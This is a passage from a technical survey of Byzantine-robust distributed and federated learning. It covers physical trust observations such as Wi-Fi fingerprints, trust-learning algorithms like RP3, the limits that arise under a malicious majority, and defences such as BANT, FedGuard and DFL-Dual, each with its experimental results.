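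Both measures allow for noise in the measured directions. Gil and colleagues estimated this noise at about 0.7 degrees, and at that level their formula treats two peaks less than about 2.8 degrees apart as a perfect match.

### The quadrotor experiment

The 2017 study tested this method with quadrotors as receivers and ten small ground robots as clients, all using ordinary Wi-Fi cards. In each run, either all ten clients were honest or one was an attacker posing as several more. The quadrotor labelled any client with a confidence below 0.5 as fake. The table compares the results with those of an older method that uses only overall signal strength.

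| Attacker | Fakes caught, fingerprint (%) | Honest clients flagged, fingerprint (%) | Fakes caught, signal strength (%) | Honest clients flagged, signal strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3 | 3.0 | 81.5 | 9.1 |
| Moving | 96.3 | 6.1 | 85.2 | 6.1 |
| Varying its power | 100.0 | 3.0 | 74.1 | 27.3 |

The advantage is largest against the attacker that varies its power, as expected from the design. The percentages are all consistent with samples of 27 fake and 33 honest clients. If those were the sample sizes, one more mistake would shift a rate by three or four points.

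Gil and colleagues also placed an honest client and an attacker at nearly the same angle from the receiver. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, the receiver could distinguish them only when they were about 3 degrees apart or more. When they were exactly in line, the confidence assigned to the honest client fell too, because its fingerprint matched the attacker's. In an ordinary room, the receiver could tell them apart even in line because their signals bounced off the walls differently, so the reflections that make radio communication difficult help this method.

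Two further tests measured the effect on the robots' work. In the first, two quadrotors tried to position themselves close to their clients while an attacker added fake ones. Without protection, they finished an average of up to 3.77 metres from the best positions over 12 runs. When they weighted each client by its confidence, the average fell to 2 centimetres. In the second, a quadrotor made deliveries to clients, some of them fake. Visiting every reported client took a path of about 42 metres. The signal-strength method reduced this to 20.9 metres and the fingerprint method to 12.1, close to the 10.9 metres needed for the honest clients alone.

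These are good results for real hardware, but the attackers had one antenna each and the receivers were always honest. The method detects false identities and locations but not false updates, so it would miss a malicious node that uses one identity and reports its true location.

Other researchers have looked for lighter hardware or stronger guarantees. The earlier *SecureArray* system used access points with many antennas, which *Crowd Vetting* (2020) considers unsuitable for mobile robots. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) instead equips each robot with small tags that reflect an incoming signal one after another. The reflections depend on the transmitter's location, which makes them a difficult identity to forge. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) objects that noisy radio signals can give only probabilistic guarantees.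 It counts types of node instead of names, and an attacker's copies of an existing node count as one type because they all share that node's digital signature. The resulting guarantee is deterministic, provided the network meets the method's conditions.

### Watermarks, cameras and lidar

Yemini and colleagues list several other physical sources of trust. One is watermarking, which tests whether sensor readings come from the machine they are supposed to describe. A controller adds small random changes to its commands and keeps them secret. If it varies a motor's speed slightly, for example, a working speed sensor should report matching variations a moment later. An attacker that replays yesterday's readings will reproduce yesterday's variations, and the controller can detect the mismatch.

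Watermarking is a borderline case under the test set out earlier, like the redundant computation in DRACO. Once the secret changes are fixed, the verdict depends only on the readings the node sends. But the check works because a real sensor picks up the changes through the physical machine, while an attacker who doesn't know the changes would have to guess them.

Camera and lidar checks are more direct. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so a robot can use it to check the location a neighbour reports. If the measurement is accurate to within a metre, a report that differs from it by ten metres is strong evidence of a fault or a lie, but a half-metre difference is very little evidence of either. A patrolling robot could also watch whether a teammate visits the places it reports visiting.

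In distributed learning, physical evidence usually concerns the sender rather than its update. For example, a camera can confirm where a robot is, but not whether the robot computed its gradient correctly. Such evidence therefore helps only if nodes that send false updates also tend to look physically suspicious.

### Agents trusted from the start

An older alternative is to secure a few agents in advance, for instance by giving some robots tamper-resistant hardware, and tell the others which agents are secure. This knowledge is also side information, but it requires no measurement.

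Trusted agents remove the usual limit on how many of the others can be malicious, but every other agent needs a link to at least one trusted agent. Yemini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for robots and improvised networks, where contact is sporadic. *Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (Dayı, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) adds that these methods only guarantee a result within the region spanned by the trusted agents' optima. If three trusted agents have optima at 0, 1 and 2, and ten ordinary honest agents have theirs at 10, the result can be no higher than 2, although the best value for all thirteen may be close to 8.

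### The trust observation

Yemini and colleagues let honest agents work out whom to trust during training. They leave the choice of sensor open and assume only that each agent i obtains a trust observation αᵢⱼ(t), a number between 0 and 1, every time it receives a message from neighbour j. A value above 0.5 suggests a legitimate transmission, a value below 0.5 suggests a malicious one, and exactly 0.5 gives no information.

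Any single observation can be wrong. The theory makes two assumptions about them:

1. The average observation is above 0.5 for an honest neighbour and below 0.5 for a malicious one. The distances from 0.5 are written E_L (positive) and E_M (negative).
2. The observations are statistically independent of one another over time.

The assumptions can be loosened. The averages may differ between pairs of agents, and the threshold can be any value that separates the two groups, not just 0.5. Some forms of dependence are also acceptable if the chance of a wrong verdict still falls quickly enough.

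The 2017 fingerprints are the standard example of a suitable source. Gil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about noise and signal paths, the expected confidence value is close to 1 for honest clients and close to 0 for fake ones.

### The algorithm

Each honest agent keeps a running total for every neighbour:

βᵢⱼ(t) = sum of (αᵢⱼ − 0.5) over all earlier rounds

It trusts neighbour j in round t if this total is not negative. At the start all totals are zero, so everyone is trusted. In each round, the agent then does the following:

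1. It counts the neighbours it currently trusts, adds one for itself, and calls the result dᵢ. It sends dᵢ to its neighbours along with its parameters xᵢ.
2. It receives the same from each neighbour, obtains a new trust observation and adds it to the total, where it will count from the next round.
3. It gives each trusted neighbour a weight of 1/(2·max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), gives the others zero, and keeps the remaining weight for its own parameters.
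4. It uses these weights in the usual serverless round of an average followed by a gradient step.

The agent can also spend the first T₀ rounds only collecting observations, without changing its parameters.

Suppose an agent has two neighbours. Its observations of the first are 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.55, so the running total is 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.25. Its observations of the second are 0.45, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, so the running total is −0.05, 0.05, −0.15 and then −0.25. The agent drops the second neighbour after one observation, readmits it after two and drops it again after three. Because no exclusion is permanent, the agent can readmit an honest neighbour after a run of bad readings.

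If the agent's parameter is now 4, the first neighbour sends 8, and both agents report d = 2, then the neighbour's weight is 1/4 and the average is 5. With a gradient of 4 at that point and a step size of 0.1, the new parameter is 4.6. The agent uses the content of the messages to compute the average, but never to choose which neighbours to include in it.

If every agent averaged its trusted neighbours equally, well-connected agents would have more influence, and the group would minimise an unevenly weighted sum of errors. The larger of the two counts is the same from both ends of a link, so two agents that trust each other give each other equal weight. Once all the verdicts are correct, every honest agent's error function counts equally. A malicious agent could lie about its count, but this cannot raise its weight above 1/(2dᵢ), and an agent always keeps at least half the weight for itself.

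### How many observations are enough

Because errors in single observations tend to cancel, the total becomes more reliable over time. Yemini and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded numbers, to show that after t observations

probability of a wrong verdict on one neighbour ≤ exp(−2tE²)

where E is E_L for an honest neighbour and E_M for a malicious one. The quality of the observations matters a great deal because E is squared. If malicious neighbours average 0.3 and honest ones 0.7, E is 0.2 in size and about 58 observations bring the bound down to 1 per cent. If the averages are 0.45 and 0.55, E is only 0.05 and the same bound takes about 921 observations.

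The error rates in the quadrotor experiment suggest that real evidence can be much better than this. If each reading gave a verdict of 0 or 1 with the error rates found for moving attackers, E would be at least 0.43, and 13 observations would be enough. This assumes that repeated readings are independent, but an honest robot standing in line with an attacker may be misjudged every time, however many readings are taken.

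The bound has to hold for any pattern of noise, so it can be very pessimistic. In the paper's main simulation, E is 0.05 and the observations are spread evenly over an interval around their average. After 100 observations, the bound allows an error probability of up to 0.61. A normal approximation gives about 0.002 when the interval is 0.6 wide and 0.015 when it is 0.8 wide. This explains why waiting for 100 rounds or fewer works well in the simulations, although the bound guarantees little after so few rounds.

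The error bounds for a single neighbour in a single round shrink geometrically, so their sum over all future rounds is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, each agent then makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability 1. There is therefore a finite time T_f, the correct classification time, after which every honest agent judges all its neighbours correctly.

The paper also bounds how late this time can be. If 15 honest agents are all linked to one another and to 30 malicious ones, they have 660 verdicts to get right. The bound puts the probability of any further mistake below 1 per cent after about 171 rounds when E = 0.2, and after about 3,280 rounds when E = 0.05.

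No agent can tell when T_f has arrived, because later misleading observations could always reverse a verdict. The algorithm therefore never produces a final list of malicious agents, and it has to keep working while some of its verdicts are wrong.

### Convergence to the honest optimum

After T_f, the honest agents behave as if the malicious ones had never existed, except that they start from wherever the attack left them. The permitted set is bounded, so the attack can only have moved them a finite distance. The steps shrink, but their sum is infinite, so the agents can travel any distance back. Yemini and colleagues prove that the agents converge with probability 1 to the exact optimum of the honest agents' average error.

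They also bound the speed. If T is the number of rounds, then the expected squared distance from the optimum, averaged over the honest agents, is at most

(4·h(T − T₀) + C(T₀)) / (μ·(T − T₀)·(T − T₀ + 1))

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the error functions, and h is a term from ordinary distributed training that grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The expression therefore shrinks like 1/T, the same order as without attackers. C(T₀) measures the harm done by malicious agents. It doesn't grow with T, and it falls exponentially as the waiting time increases. Its contribution to the error shrinks like 1/T², so it eventually becomes smaller than the ordinary error.

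This is a much stronger guarantee than that of W-MSR's trimming, which ensures only that the result lies somewhere in the region of the honest agents' individual optima. The network can also be much sparser, because the honest agents only need to remain connected to one another without the malicious ones. The impossibility result of Sundaram and Gharesifard doesn't apply, because the trust observation is supposed to identify even an attacker whose messages look perfectly honest.

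The proof requires strongly convex error functions, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum, and this excludes neural networks. It also requires a bounded permitted set that the agents know in advance. The constants in the bound are large. For a simple one-parameter example, the paper estimates that they would dominate the bound for about 100,000 rounds, even without attackers. The errors in simulations were much smaller than the bound.

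The agents reach the optimum even if they don't wait before training (T₀ = 0), because each gradient step pulls them towards it and the effect of early errors fades. The same researchers earlier studied agents that only average their starting values to reach agreement. No gradient pulls those agents back, so a false value accepted in the first few rounds permanently shifts the value they agree on. A longer wait therefore makes that value more accurate, whereas in optimisation it mostly affects how fast the agents reach the optimum.

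### The simulation

Yemini and colleagues tested the algorithm with 15 honest agents and either 15 or 30 malicious ones. They linked every malicious agent to every honest agent to give the attack as much influence as possible. The honest agents solved a regression problem with five parameters, inside a ball of radius 30. In every round, every malicious agent sent the permitted point furthest from the optimum, 60 units away on the opposite side of the ball. The results are averages over 100 runs.

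The honest agents approached the optimum in both cases, including the one with twice as many malicious agents as honest ones. The waiting time mainly affected how quickly they got there. In a one-parameter version, waiting longer than 25 rounds did not help when the observations were less noisy, but waiting up to 100 rounds helped when they were noisier.

The normal approximation explains part of this pattern. With 30 malicious neighbours and the less noisy observations, an honest agent would still trust about two of them after 25 rounds and almost none after 100. With 15 malicious neighbours and noisier observations, it would also trust about two after 25 rounds, and after 100 it would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of trusting one. In a further test, where observations were always exactly 0 or 1, the noisiest kind possible for a given average, waiting beyond 100 rounds could still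 reduce the error.

The paper compares its method with a version of W-MSR adapted to several parameters, which failed to reach the optimum. This is unsurprising, because W-MSR could tolerate at most about two malicious agents in this network even with one parameter, and the adapted version tolerates fewer as the number of parameters grows. In a talk on this work, *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Cyberphysical Systems*, Nedich, Yemini and colleagues (2026) show a similar simulation in which W-MSR has F = 0, so it discards nothing. They acknowledge that the method is "not really specially tailored to solve the problem". The comparison illustrates what extra evidence can achieve, but it doesn't show which method would do better within W-MSR's limits.

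The experiment simulated the trust observations, drawing them independently in every round from distributions with averages of 0.55 and 0.45, so they satisfied the theory's assumptions by construction. It confirms that the algorithm works when such observations are available, but it involved no radios or cameras. The 2017 experiment used real radios but did not include distributed learning. Together, the two experiments make the approach plausible, but neither tests the whole process from a physical signal to a trained model.

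### One-way links and shared opinions

So far, any two linked agents could receive each other's messages. In practice, a robot with a strong transmitter may reach others whose signals are too weak to reach it. The links then form a directed graph, and an agent can no longer collect trust observations about everyone who receives its messages. This is a problem because many algorithms for directed networks need each agent to divide what it sends among its recipients, and any share assigned to a malicious recipient is lost to the honest agents.

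In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, Akgün, Gil and colleagues (2022) solve this by having agents share trust scores. Each agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every other agent in the network. If it receives messages from an agent directly, it sets that agent's score to 1 or 0 according to its own running total. Otherwise, it averages the scores that its trusted neighbours held for that agent in the previous round. It trusts any agent with a score of at least 0.5. For example, if an agent's three trusted neighbours score a distant agent 1, 1 and 0, it gives the distant agent a score of 0.67 and trusts it.

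Malicious agents can spread false opinions only while an honest agent trusts them. Once all the direct verdicts are correct, accurate opinions spread through the honest part of the network and gradually replace the false ones. Akgün and colleagues prove that every honest agent eventually judges every other agent correctly, with probability 1. For this result to hold, honest agents must be able to reach one another along the one-way links, and each malicious agent must send messages directly to at least one honest agent.

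The proof also gives an upper limit on how long the opinions take to settle once the direct verdicts are correct. In a network where each agent hears from at most five others and no two agents are more than three links apart, the limit is about 259 rounds. If each agent hears from up to ten others and agents can be four links apart, it rises to nearly 28,000, so it gives little practical guidance for larger networks. In simulations on rings and random networks, all the honest agents learned whom to trust.

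Agents that share opinions about other nodes combine the two families of defence. An agent first judges its neighbours by physical evidence, then uses messages from those it trusts to judge distant nodes. *Crowd Vetting* applies a similar idea to flocks of robots that follow a moving object, where neighbours help one another reject false identities.

### Faster convergence with RP3

Dayı and colleagues point out that the algorithm of Yemini and colleagues needs two-way links and a bounded permitted set, and that its shrinking steps make it slow. If the error falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, reducing it a thousandfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Their alternative, RP3 (Resilient Projected Push-Pull), converges geometrically, meaning the error falls by at least a fixed percentage per round on average. At 1 per cent per round, a thousandfold reduction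 takes about 690 rounds.

RP3 uses gradient tracking. Agents exchange a second set of numbers alongside their parameters, and each uses these to estimate the gradient of the whole group's error instead of relying on its own. This allows the step size to stay constant. But attackers can falsify the tracking numbers as well as the parameters, and in ordinary gradient tracking the damage would be permanent. The method works only if the tracking numbers add up to the sum of all the agents' gradients, and nothing restores that balance after an attacker has disturbed it. The agents could restore it by restarting once they had excluded every attacker, but they never know when they have done so.

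RP3 therefore has each agent track a cumulative number s, and use only its change from one round to the next:

sᵢ(k + 1) = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ·sⱼ(k) + ∇fᵢ(xᵢ(k)), limited to the set Sₖ

The weights C divide each agent's number among the recipients it trusts. Suppose false messages have pushed the honest agents' total to 500, and their true gradients now add up to 3. If the attackers are excluded and the limit has no effect, the next total is 503, and the change of 3 is correct regardless of the earlier damage.

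The limit Sₖ controls how far attackers can shift the values while agents are still learning whom to trust. A fixed limit would eventually interfere with honest values, because s can keep growing even without an attack. The limit therefore grows over time, fast enough that it stops affecting honest agents but slowly enough to restrict the early harm. A similar technique lets RP3 handle problems that have no bounded permitted set.

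Dayı and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps and suitable sets, RP3 reaches the honest nodes' optimum with probability 1 and converges geometrically in expectation. The proof still requires strongly convex error functions and the main assumptions about trust observations. They tested RP3 numerically on averaging and on robots tracking a target.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

*How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2025), a survey in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, sets out the case for physical evidence. According to the survey, such evidence should become easier to obtain with sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks, which are due to provide positioning as a default service. A device could then check a neighbour's reported location without spinning on the spot or carrying special antennas.

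The theory still depends on quite restrictive assumptions. In a May 2026 talk at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, Nedich and colleagues described optimisation over directed networks as challenging and listed three open questions. Two of these were how to handle network links that change over time, as they do whenever robots move, and how to handle a changing set of malicious agents, including those that attack only intermittently. They said work on the changing set of agents had begun but was far from finished.

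The remaining question is how agents can learn from observations that depend on one another. Radio signals measured a fraction of a second apart reflect off the same walls, so the readings may repeat the same error. If each reading appeared ten times, an agent with E = 0.05 would need about 9,210 readings instead of 921 to reach the same 1 per cent bound.

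## Whether a defence can withstand a malicious majority

The message-based guarantees described so far require honest nodes to outnumber malicious ones, either across the whole system or in each agent's neighbourhood. Zeno and the algorithm of Yemini and colleagues use side information and do not need an honest majority. A symmetry argument shows that no message-based rule can do without one.

### Ten nodes that split evenly

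Suppose ten nodes each report a value for one parameter. Nodes 1 to 5 send +1 and nodes 6 to 10 send −1. It may be that nodes 1 to 5 are honest, with data that all give a gradient of +1, and nodes 6 to 10 are lying. It may instead be that nodes 6 to 10 are honest, with data that all give a gradient of −1, and nodes 1 to 5 are lying.

The server receives the same number from each of the ten nodes in both worlds, so a message-based rule returns the same answer z in both. Its error is |z − 1| in the first world and |z + 1| in the second. These add up to at least 2, so the error is at least 1 in one of the worlds. If the reports were plus and minus a million, the error in one of the worlds would be at least a million, even though the honest nodes all agree.

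Keeping a history of messages doesn't help, because the malicious nodes can follow the training algorithm on invented data in every round. Choosing at random between +1 and −1 doesn't help either, because the choice is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The argument also covers larger majorities. If seven of the ten nodes are malicious, three of them can imitate a rival honest group of three, and the other four can send anything.

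When half or more of the nodes may be malicious, the argument rules out any guarantee of a single answer close to the honest one. It assumes that both worlds are possible. A server that knew in advance that the gradient must be positive could dismiss the second world, but that knowledge would have come from a source other than the messages.

A server without such knowledge can still return both candidates, +1 and −1, one of which must be right. It may also find the right answer if the attackers fail to imitate an honest group. FoolsGold, the defence in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), relies on such a failure. It reduces the influence of clients whose contributions are unusually alike, which tends to happen when one attacker runs many fake clients for a single purpose. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. In the paper's demonstration of the problem,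 each of ten honest clients held images of a different digit, so their contributions varied a lot. Attackers who varied their contributions as much would escape this check.

### A short list and a few verified examples

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied how much can be learned when only a fraction α of the data is genuine and the rest may be anything. In distributed learning, each data point could be one node's update. Their goal, known as list-decodable learning, was to produce a list of at most m answers, at least one of which is within a set distance of the truth.

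The list must have room for about 1/α answers. If a fifth of the points are genuine (α = 0.2), the false ones can form four more clusters that look just as convincing. The number of convincing answers is limited because each needs enough points to support it. False points close to the genuine ones can shift an estimate only slightly, and those far away form their own clusters, which the algorithm can separate. For α of one half or less, Charikar and colleagues prove that at least one answer on the list lies within about σ/√α of the true mean, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ measures how widely the genuine points scatter in any one direction. This distance is about 2.2σ for α = 0.2 and 10σ for α = 0.01.

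The server can then use a small set of verified points to choose among the candidates. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and they estimate that choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points. Suppose two candidates are 2 units apart and one is exactly right. The gradients of verified examples scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the server averages nine of them and picks the nearer candidate. Only noise along the line between the candidates can cause a wrong choice. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of that noise to a third of a unit, so the server chooses wrongly about once in 740 attempts.

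The same nine examples would be almost useless for estimating the update directly. With a million parameters, their average would typically be about 333 units from the true update, because small errors add up across the parameters. A trusted dataset that is far too small to train a model can therefore be large enough to identify which group of nodes to trust. This helps explain how FLTrust could withstand malicious majorities in experiments with only 100 root examples.

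The reduction also works the other way. If k verified points are enough to solve a problem, an algorithm with no verified points can try about (1/α)ᵏ random groups of k untrusted points. At least one group is likely to be entirely genuine, so the list of results is likely to contain a good answer. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, the list has about 125 entries.

A list can still be too inaccurate to be useful. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, note that every efficient method before theirs had an error of at least the order of √log(1/α), however much data it had, and that short lists make such an error unavoidable. They show that a longer list can reach any desired error ε when the genuine points follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. The necessary length is on the order of

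L = exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Choosing from the list takes on the order of log L/ε² verified points. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, ignoring constants, this gives about 2,200 candidates and 31 verified points.

The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the efficient algorithm needs on the order of exp(L) untrusted points, a number with about 950 digits in this example. It shows that a malicious majority doesn't impose a fixed error once a few points are trustworthy. Both papers assume that the genuine points come from one distribution, which would not hold if honest nodes had different kinds of data.

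### A receiver with its own observation

Outside evidence can help even when it is no more accurate than the reports it checks. *Byzantine Distributed Function Computation* (Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues, 2025) studies a receiver that collects reports from several users and also has its own observation, which is statistically related to theirs. The receiver must either compute a function of the users' true observations, with only a vanishing share of errors, or correctly identify a malicious user.

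For example, suppose a single sender watches 1,000 die rolls and reports each number. The receiver has only a noisy instrument that shows whether each roll was odd or even and is right 90 per cent of the time. An honest sender's reports should match the instrument on about 900 rolls. If the sender misreports an odd number as even, or the reverse, on a tenth of the rolls, the expected number of matches falls to 820. The standard deviation for an honest sender is only about 9.5 matches, so the receiver will almost certainly notice the misreporting.

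The receiver can therefore learn almost every time whether a result was odd or even, although its own instrument gets this wrong a tenth of the time. But it can't verify more than whether results are odd or even, because a sender who reports every 2 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2 leaves all the expected frequencies unchanged. In general, the receiver can verify only the features of a report that affect what it should expect to observe.

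With two users, at most one of them malicious, the same reports could come from user 1 lying about one set of true observations or from user 2 lying about another. The receiver then can't name either user without risking a false accusation, so it has to compute an answer that is correct in both cases. Anilkumar and colleagues prove that it can succeed exactly when the function has the same value in both cases of every such pair. If exactly one user's dishonesty could explain the observed frequencies, the receiver names that user. Otherwise, it applies the function to the reports, with an adjustment for combinations that should never occur.

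The two groups of five nodes illustrate the same principle. The function "honest gradient" is +1 in one world and −1 in the other, so it fails the condition. If all ten nodes had reported 3 for a second parameter, the server could have used that value, because it would be correct in both worlds. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026), a survey of this research, finds the same principle behind the impossibility proofs for several kinds of communication with malicious participants.

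Anilkumar and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of malicious users, including all of them. Whenever the receiver identifies a malicious user, it can remove that user and start again with the rest. Colluding users are harder to identify because they can use one another's observations to make their lies consistent. An earlier method that checked users one at a time doesn't generalise to colluding users.

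The theorem shows which side information would be sufficient, but only under strict conditions. The receiver must know the exact joint distribution of everyone's observations, and the observations must be independent over time. Attackers must know nothing about the receiver's observation beyond what they can infer from their own. In federated learning, the server doesn't know the distribution of honest updates, which also changes as the model improves, so practical evidence has to come from training experiments.

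### Training with mostly malicious clients

To use Zeno, the operator must set the number of updates to discard at or above the number of malicious workers. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, remove this setting. Their method, BANT, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026 under the title *Bant*. The server holds a small trial dataset and measures how much each client's gradient would reduce the error f̂ on it:

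reductionᵢ = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γ·gᵢ)

It treats negative reductions as zero and updates each client's weight:

new wᵢ = (1 − β)·(old wᵢ) + β·reductionᵢ / (sum of all reductions)

The server then applies the weighted gradients, leaving out any that failed to reduce the trial error in this round.

Suppose three clients start with equal weights and β is 0.5. The first gradient reduces the trial error by 0.3, the second reduces it by 0.1 and the third increases it. The new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17, but the server ignores the third client for now. Keeping some weight lets an honest client recover from an unlucky batch of data, though Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also lets a malicious client recover. In a variant called AutoBANT, the server instead searches for the weights that minimise the trial error.

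For convex error functions, BANT provably converges with only one honest client per round, up to an error that depends on how much honest clients' data differ and on the size of the trial dataset. A server that ignored its clients and simply minimised the error on the trial dataset would be left with the same two kinds of error. As with FLTrust, the case for using the clients therefore depends on experiments.

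In the main experiment, ten clients held 5,000 small photographs each and the server held 500. Molodtsov and colleagues tested wrong labels, reversed gradients, random gradients and two attacks from earlier research. In inner product manipulation (IPM), malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by −0.5. In A Little Is Enough (ALIE), they keep their false updates within the normal range of variation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the share of malicious clients in each heading. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

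| Method | No attack | Wrong labels, 50% | Reversed, 60% | Random, 50% | IPM, 70% | ALIE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Centered clipping with neighbour averaging | 91.5 | 88.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 69.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Zeno | 91.0 | 15.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| BANT | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 72.5 | 85.6 |
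| AutoBANT | 90.6 | 88.4 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 66.6 | 88.2 |

BANT and AutoBANT were the only methods in the table that kept working under every attack, but the message-based clipping rule did better than both when half the clients had wrong labels. This is compatible with the symmetry argument, because clients with randomly wrong labels don't imitate a second honest group.

The comparison with the older side-information methods is less convincing. Zeno needs to discard at least as many updates as there are malicious clients, but it discarded only three per round, and at least four of the ten clients were malicious in every attack. In a second experiment, five hospitals trained a model to detect heart abnormalities, and the server used 100 recordings from a public dataset. When three hospitals sent random gradients, the score for detecting atrial fibrillation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 with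 BANT. With Zeno, it was 0.16 when two updates were discarded and 0.95 when three were. BANT's practical advantage is that it doesn't require guessing how many updates to discard.

FLTrust scores each client separately against the server's update, so it should give reversed gradients no weight if the honest ones point roughly the same way as the server's. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failures to a reliance on an honest majority, but its collapse under gradient reversal may instead reflect how they set it up.

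None of the five attacks was tailored to BANT. An attacker who knew the method could send gradients that slightly reduce the trial error while adding a backdoor that the trial data can't reveal. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the trial data. Five hundred photographs alone would be very unlikely to give 85 per cent accuracy, so the clients probably contributed a great deal in the first experiment. Their contribution is harder to judge for the heart recordings.

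Two related methods had similar results. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client, and the paper bounds how far the result can be from the optimum. The method outperformed the median, trimmed mean and Krum under the standard attacks of wrong labels, reversed updates and added noise. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), the server both learns from its own data and uses them to filter updates. The paper reports large improvements in accuracy when a high share of clients are malicious.

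### Recognising attacks by their effect on shared data

In *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the server instead sends every client the same few trusted examples, copied many times, to train on along with the client's own data. Models are usually more confident about examples they have trained on, and privacy attackers use this effect to find out whose data a model has seen. A falsified model should lose some of this confidence.

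Before training, the server builds 100 practice models, some honest and some falsified by known attacks. It compares each model's predictions with those of an honest reference model and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. During training, it runs every client's model on the shared examples and excludes the clients whose models the classifier labels malicious. If this would exclude every client, the server keeps the one whose predictions are closest to the reference.

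The main test had 30 clients, up to 27 of them malicious, and seven attacks running at the same time. These were wrong labels, backdoors, reversed updates, random parameters, flipped bits, small added noise and shrunken parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 27 malicious clients and evenly spread data. "Loss ranking" keeps the updates that most reduce the error on the clean examples, and is given the number of malicious clients.

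| Method | Digits | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 98.6 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| FedGuard | 96.2 | 87.9 | 97.8 |
| Median | 75.7 | 63.4 | 0.4 |
| FLTrust | 26.2 | 23.6 | 3.3 |
| Loss ranking | 9.7 | 10.0 | 97.8 |

FedGuard's accuracy with three honest clients is impressive, but the median's result on the digits shows that this was far from the worst possible attack. If all 27 malicious clients had sent the same false update, they would have controlled the median. The seven attacks partly counteracted one another, and some of them, such as changing half the labels, leave much of an update intact. FLTrust also had an unusually difficult task because its root dataset was as small as FedGuard's, at 0.01 per cent of the data. For the digits, that is six or seven images, compared with 100 in FLTrust's original tests.

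Jiang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They trained the classifier on simulations of known attacks, so its accuracy against a new one is uncertain. FedGuard also gives its trusted examples to every client, including the malicious ones. In the theory of Anilkumar and colleagues, the receiver's observation is useful because attackers can't see it. A malicious client could train honestly on FedGuard's examples, so that its model looks confident where it should, and falsify the model's behaviour on everything else.

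There is no baseline trained on the trusted examples alone, although six or seven digits could hardly produce a model with 96 per cent accuracy. A comparison with an honest client trained alone on its own 2,000 or so digits would be more informative. Without that comparison, it is unknown how much combining the three honest clients helps.

### An agent surrounded by attackers

In a network without a server, an honest agent's own data is evidence that no neighbour can falsify. A defence that compares neighbours with the agent's own model therefore uses side information. *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a defence, DFL-Dual, designed for agents whose neighbours are mostly malicious.

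Each agent first measures the distance between every pair of models it has, including its own. Because false models can be hard to recognise from their parameters alone, it also reconstructs a rough artificial dataset from each model's latest change and measures the distances between these datasets. For each model, it uses the combined distances to split the others into two groups and keeps the group closer in direction to its own model. It then scores the model by its distance from that group. Finally, it splits all the models into two groups by these scores and averages the group more similar to its own model. The attackers' majority doesn't decide the outcome, because the agent chooses groups by their average similarity to its own model, not by their size.

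The accompanying *Supplementary Material for CVPR’2024 Paper* reports the hardest test, in which eight of ten agents were malicious. The two honest agents were linked to each other, and all their other neighbours were malicious. Across six attacks, DFL-Dual reached about 96 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 44 to 46 per cent on small photographs. Plain averaging reached 95 and 50 per cent in the standard network without attackers. Three of the attacks planted backdoors, which succeeded against DFL-Dual at most about 6 per cent of the time. Under the ALIE attack on the photographs, backdoors succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against every other method.

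Some simpler methods did well against particular attacks. When the malicious agents used wrong labels for the photographs, a version of Multi-Krum in which each agent averages the models closest to its own reached 45.1 per cent, the same as DFL-Dual. This version was given the number of malicious neighbours each agent had.

Sun and colleagues allow for adaptive attackers who know every honest agent's model, but their experiments with eight malicious agents test only attacks from earlier research. The experiments also omit the most important baseline, an agent that ignores its neighbours and trains alone. That agent's own data are the trusted data here, and with 60,000 digits split among ten agents, it would have about 6,000 on average. Accuracy of 96 per cent shows that the attackers failed to ruin the model, but the two honest agents might have done as well without communicating.

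### How plausible a malicious majority is

Proponents of message-based methods can reply that a malicious majority is unlikely in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent a realistic ceiling for the share of malicious nodes, which is far below one half. An attacker would need to take over more than half a billion phones to control most of Gboard's installations. In a consortium of hospitals, where all the members are known, an attacker would have to compromise a majority of them at once.

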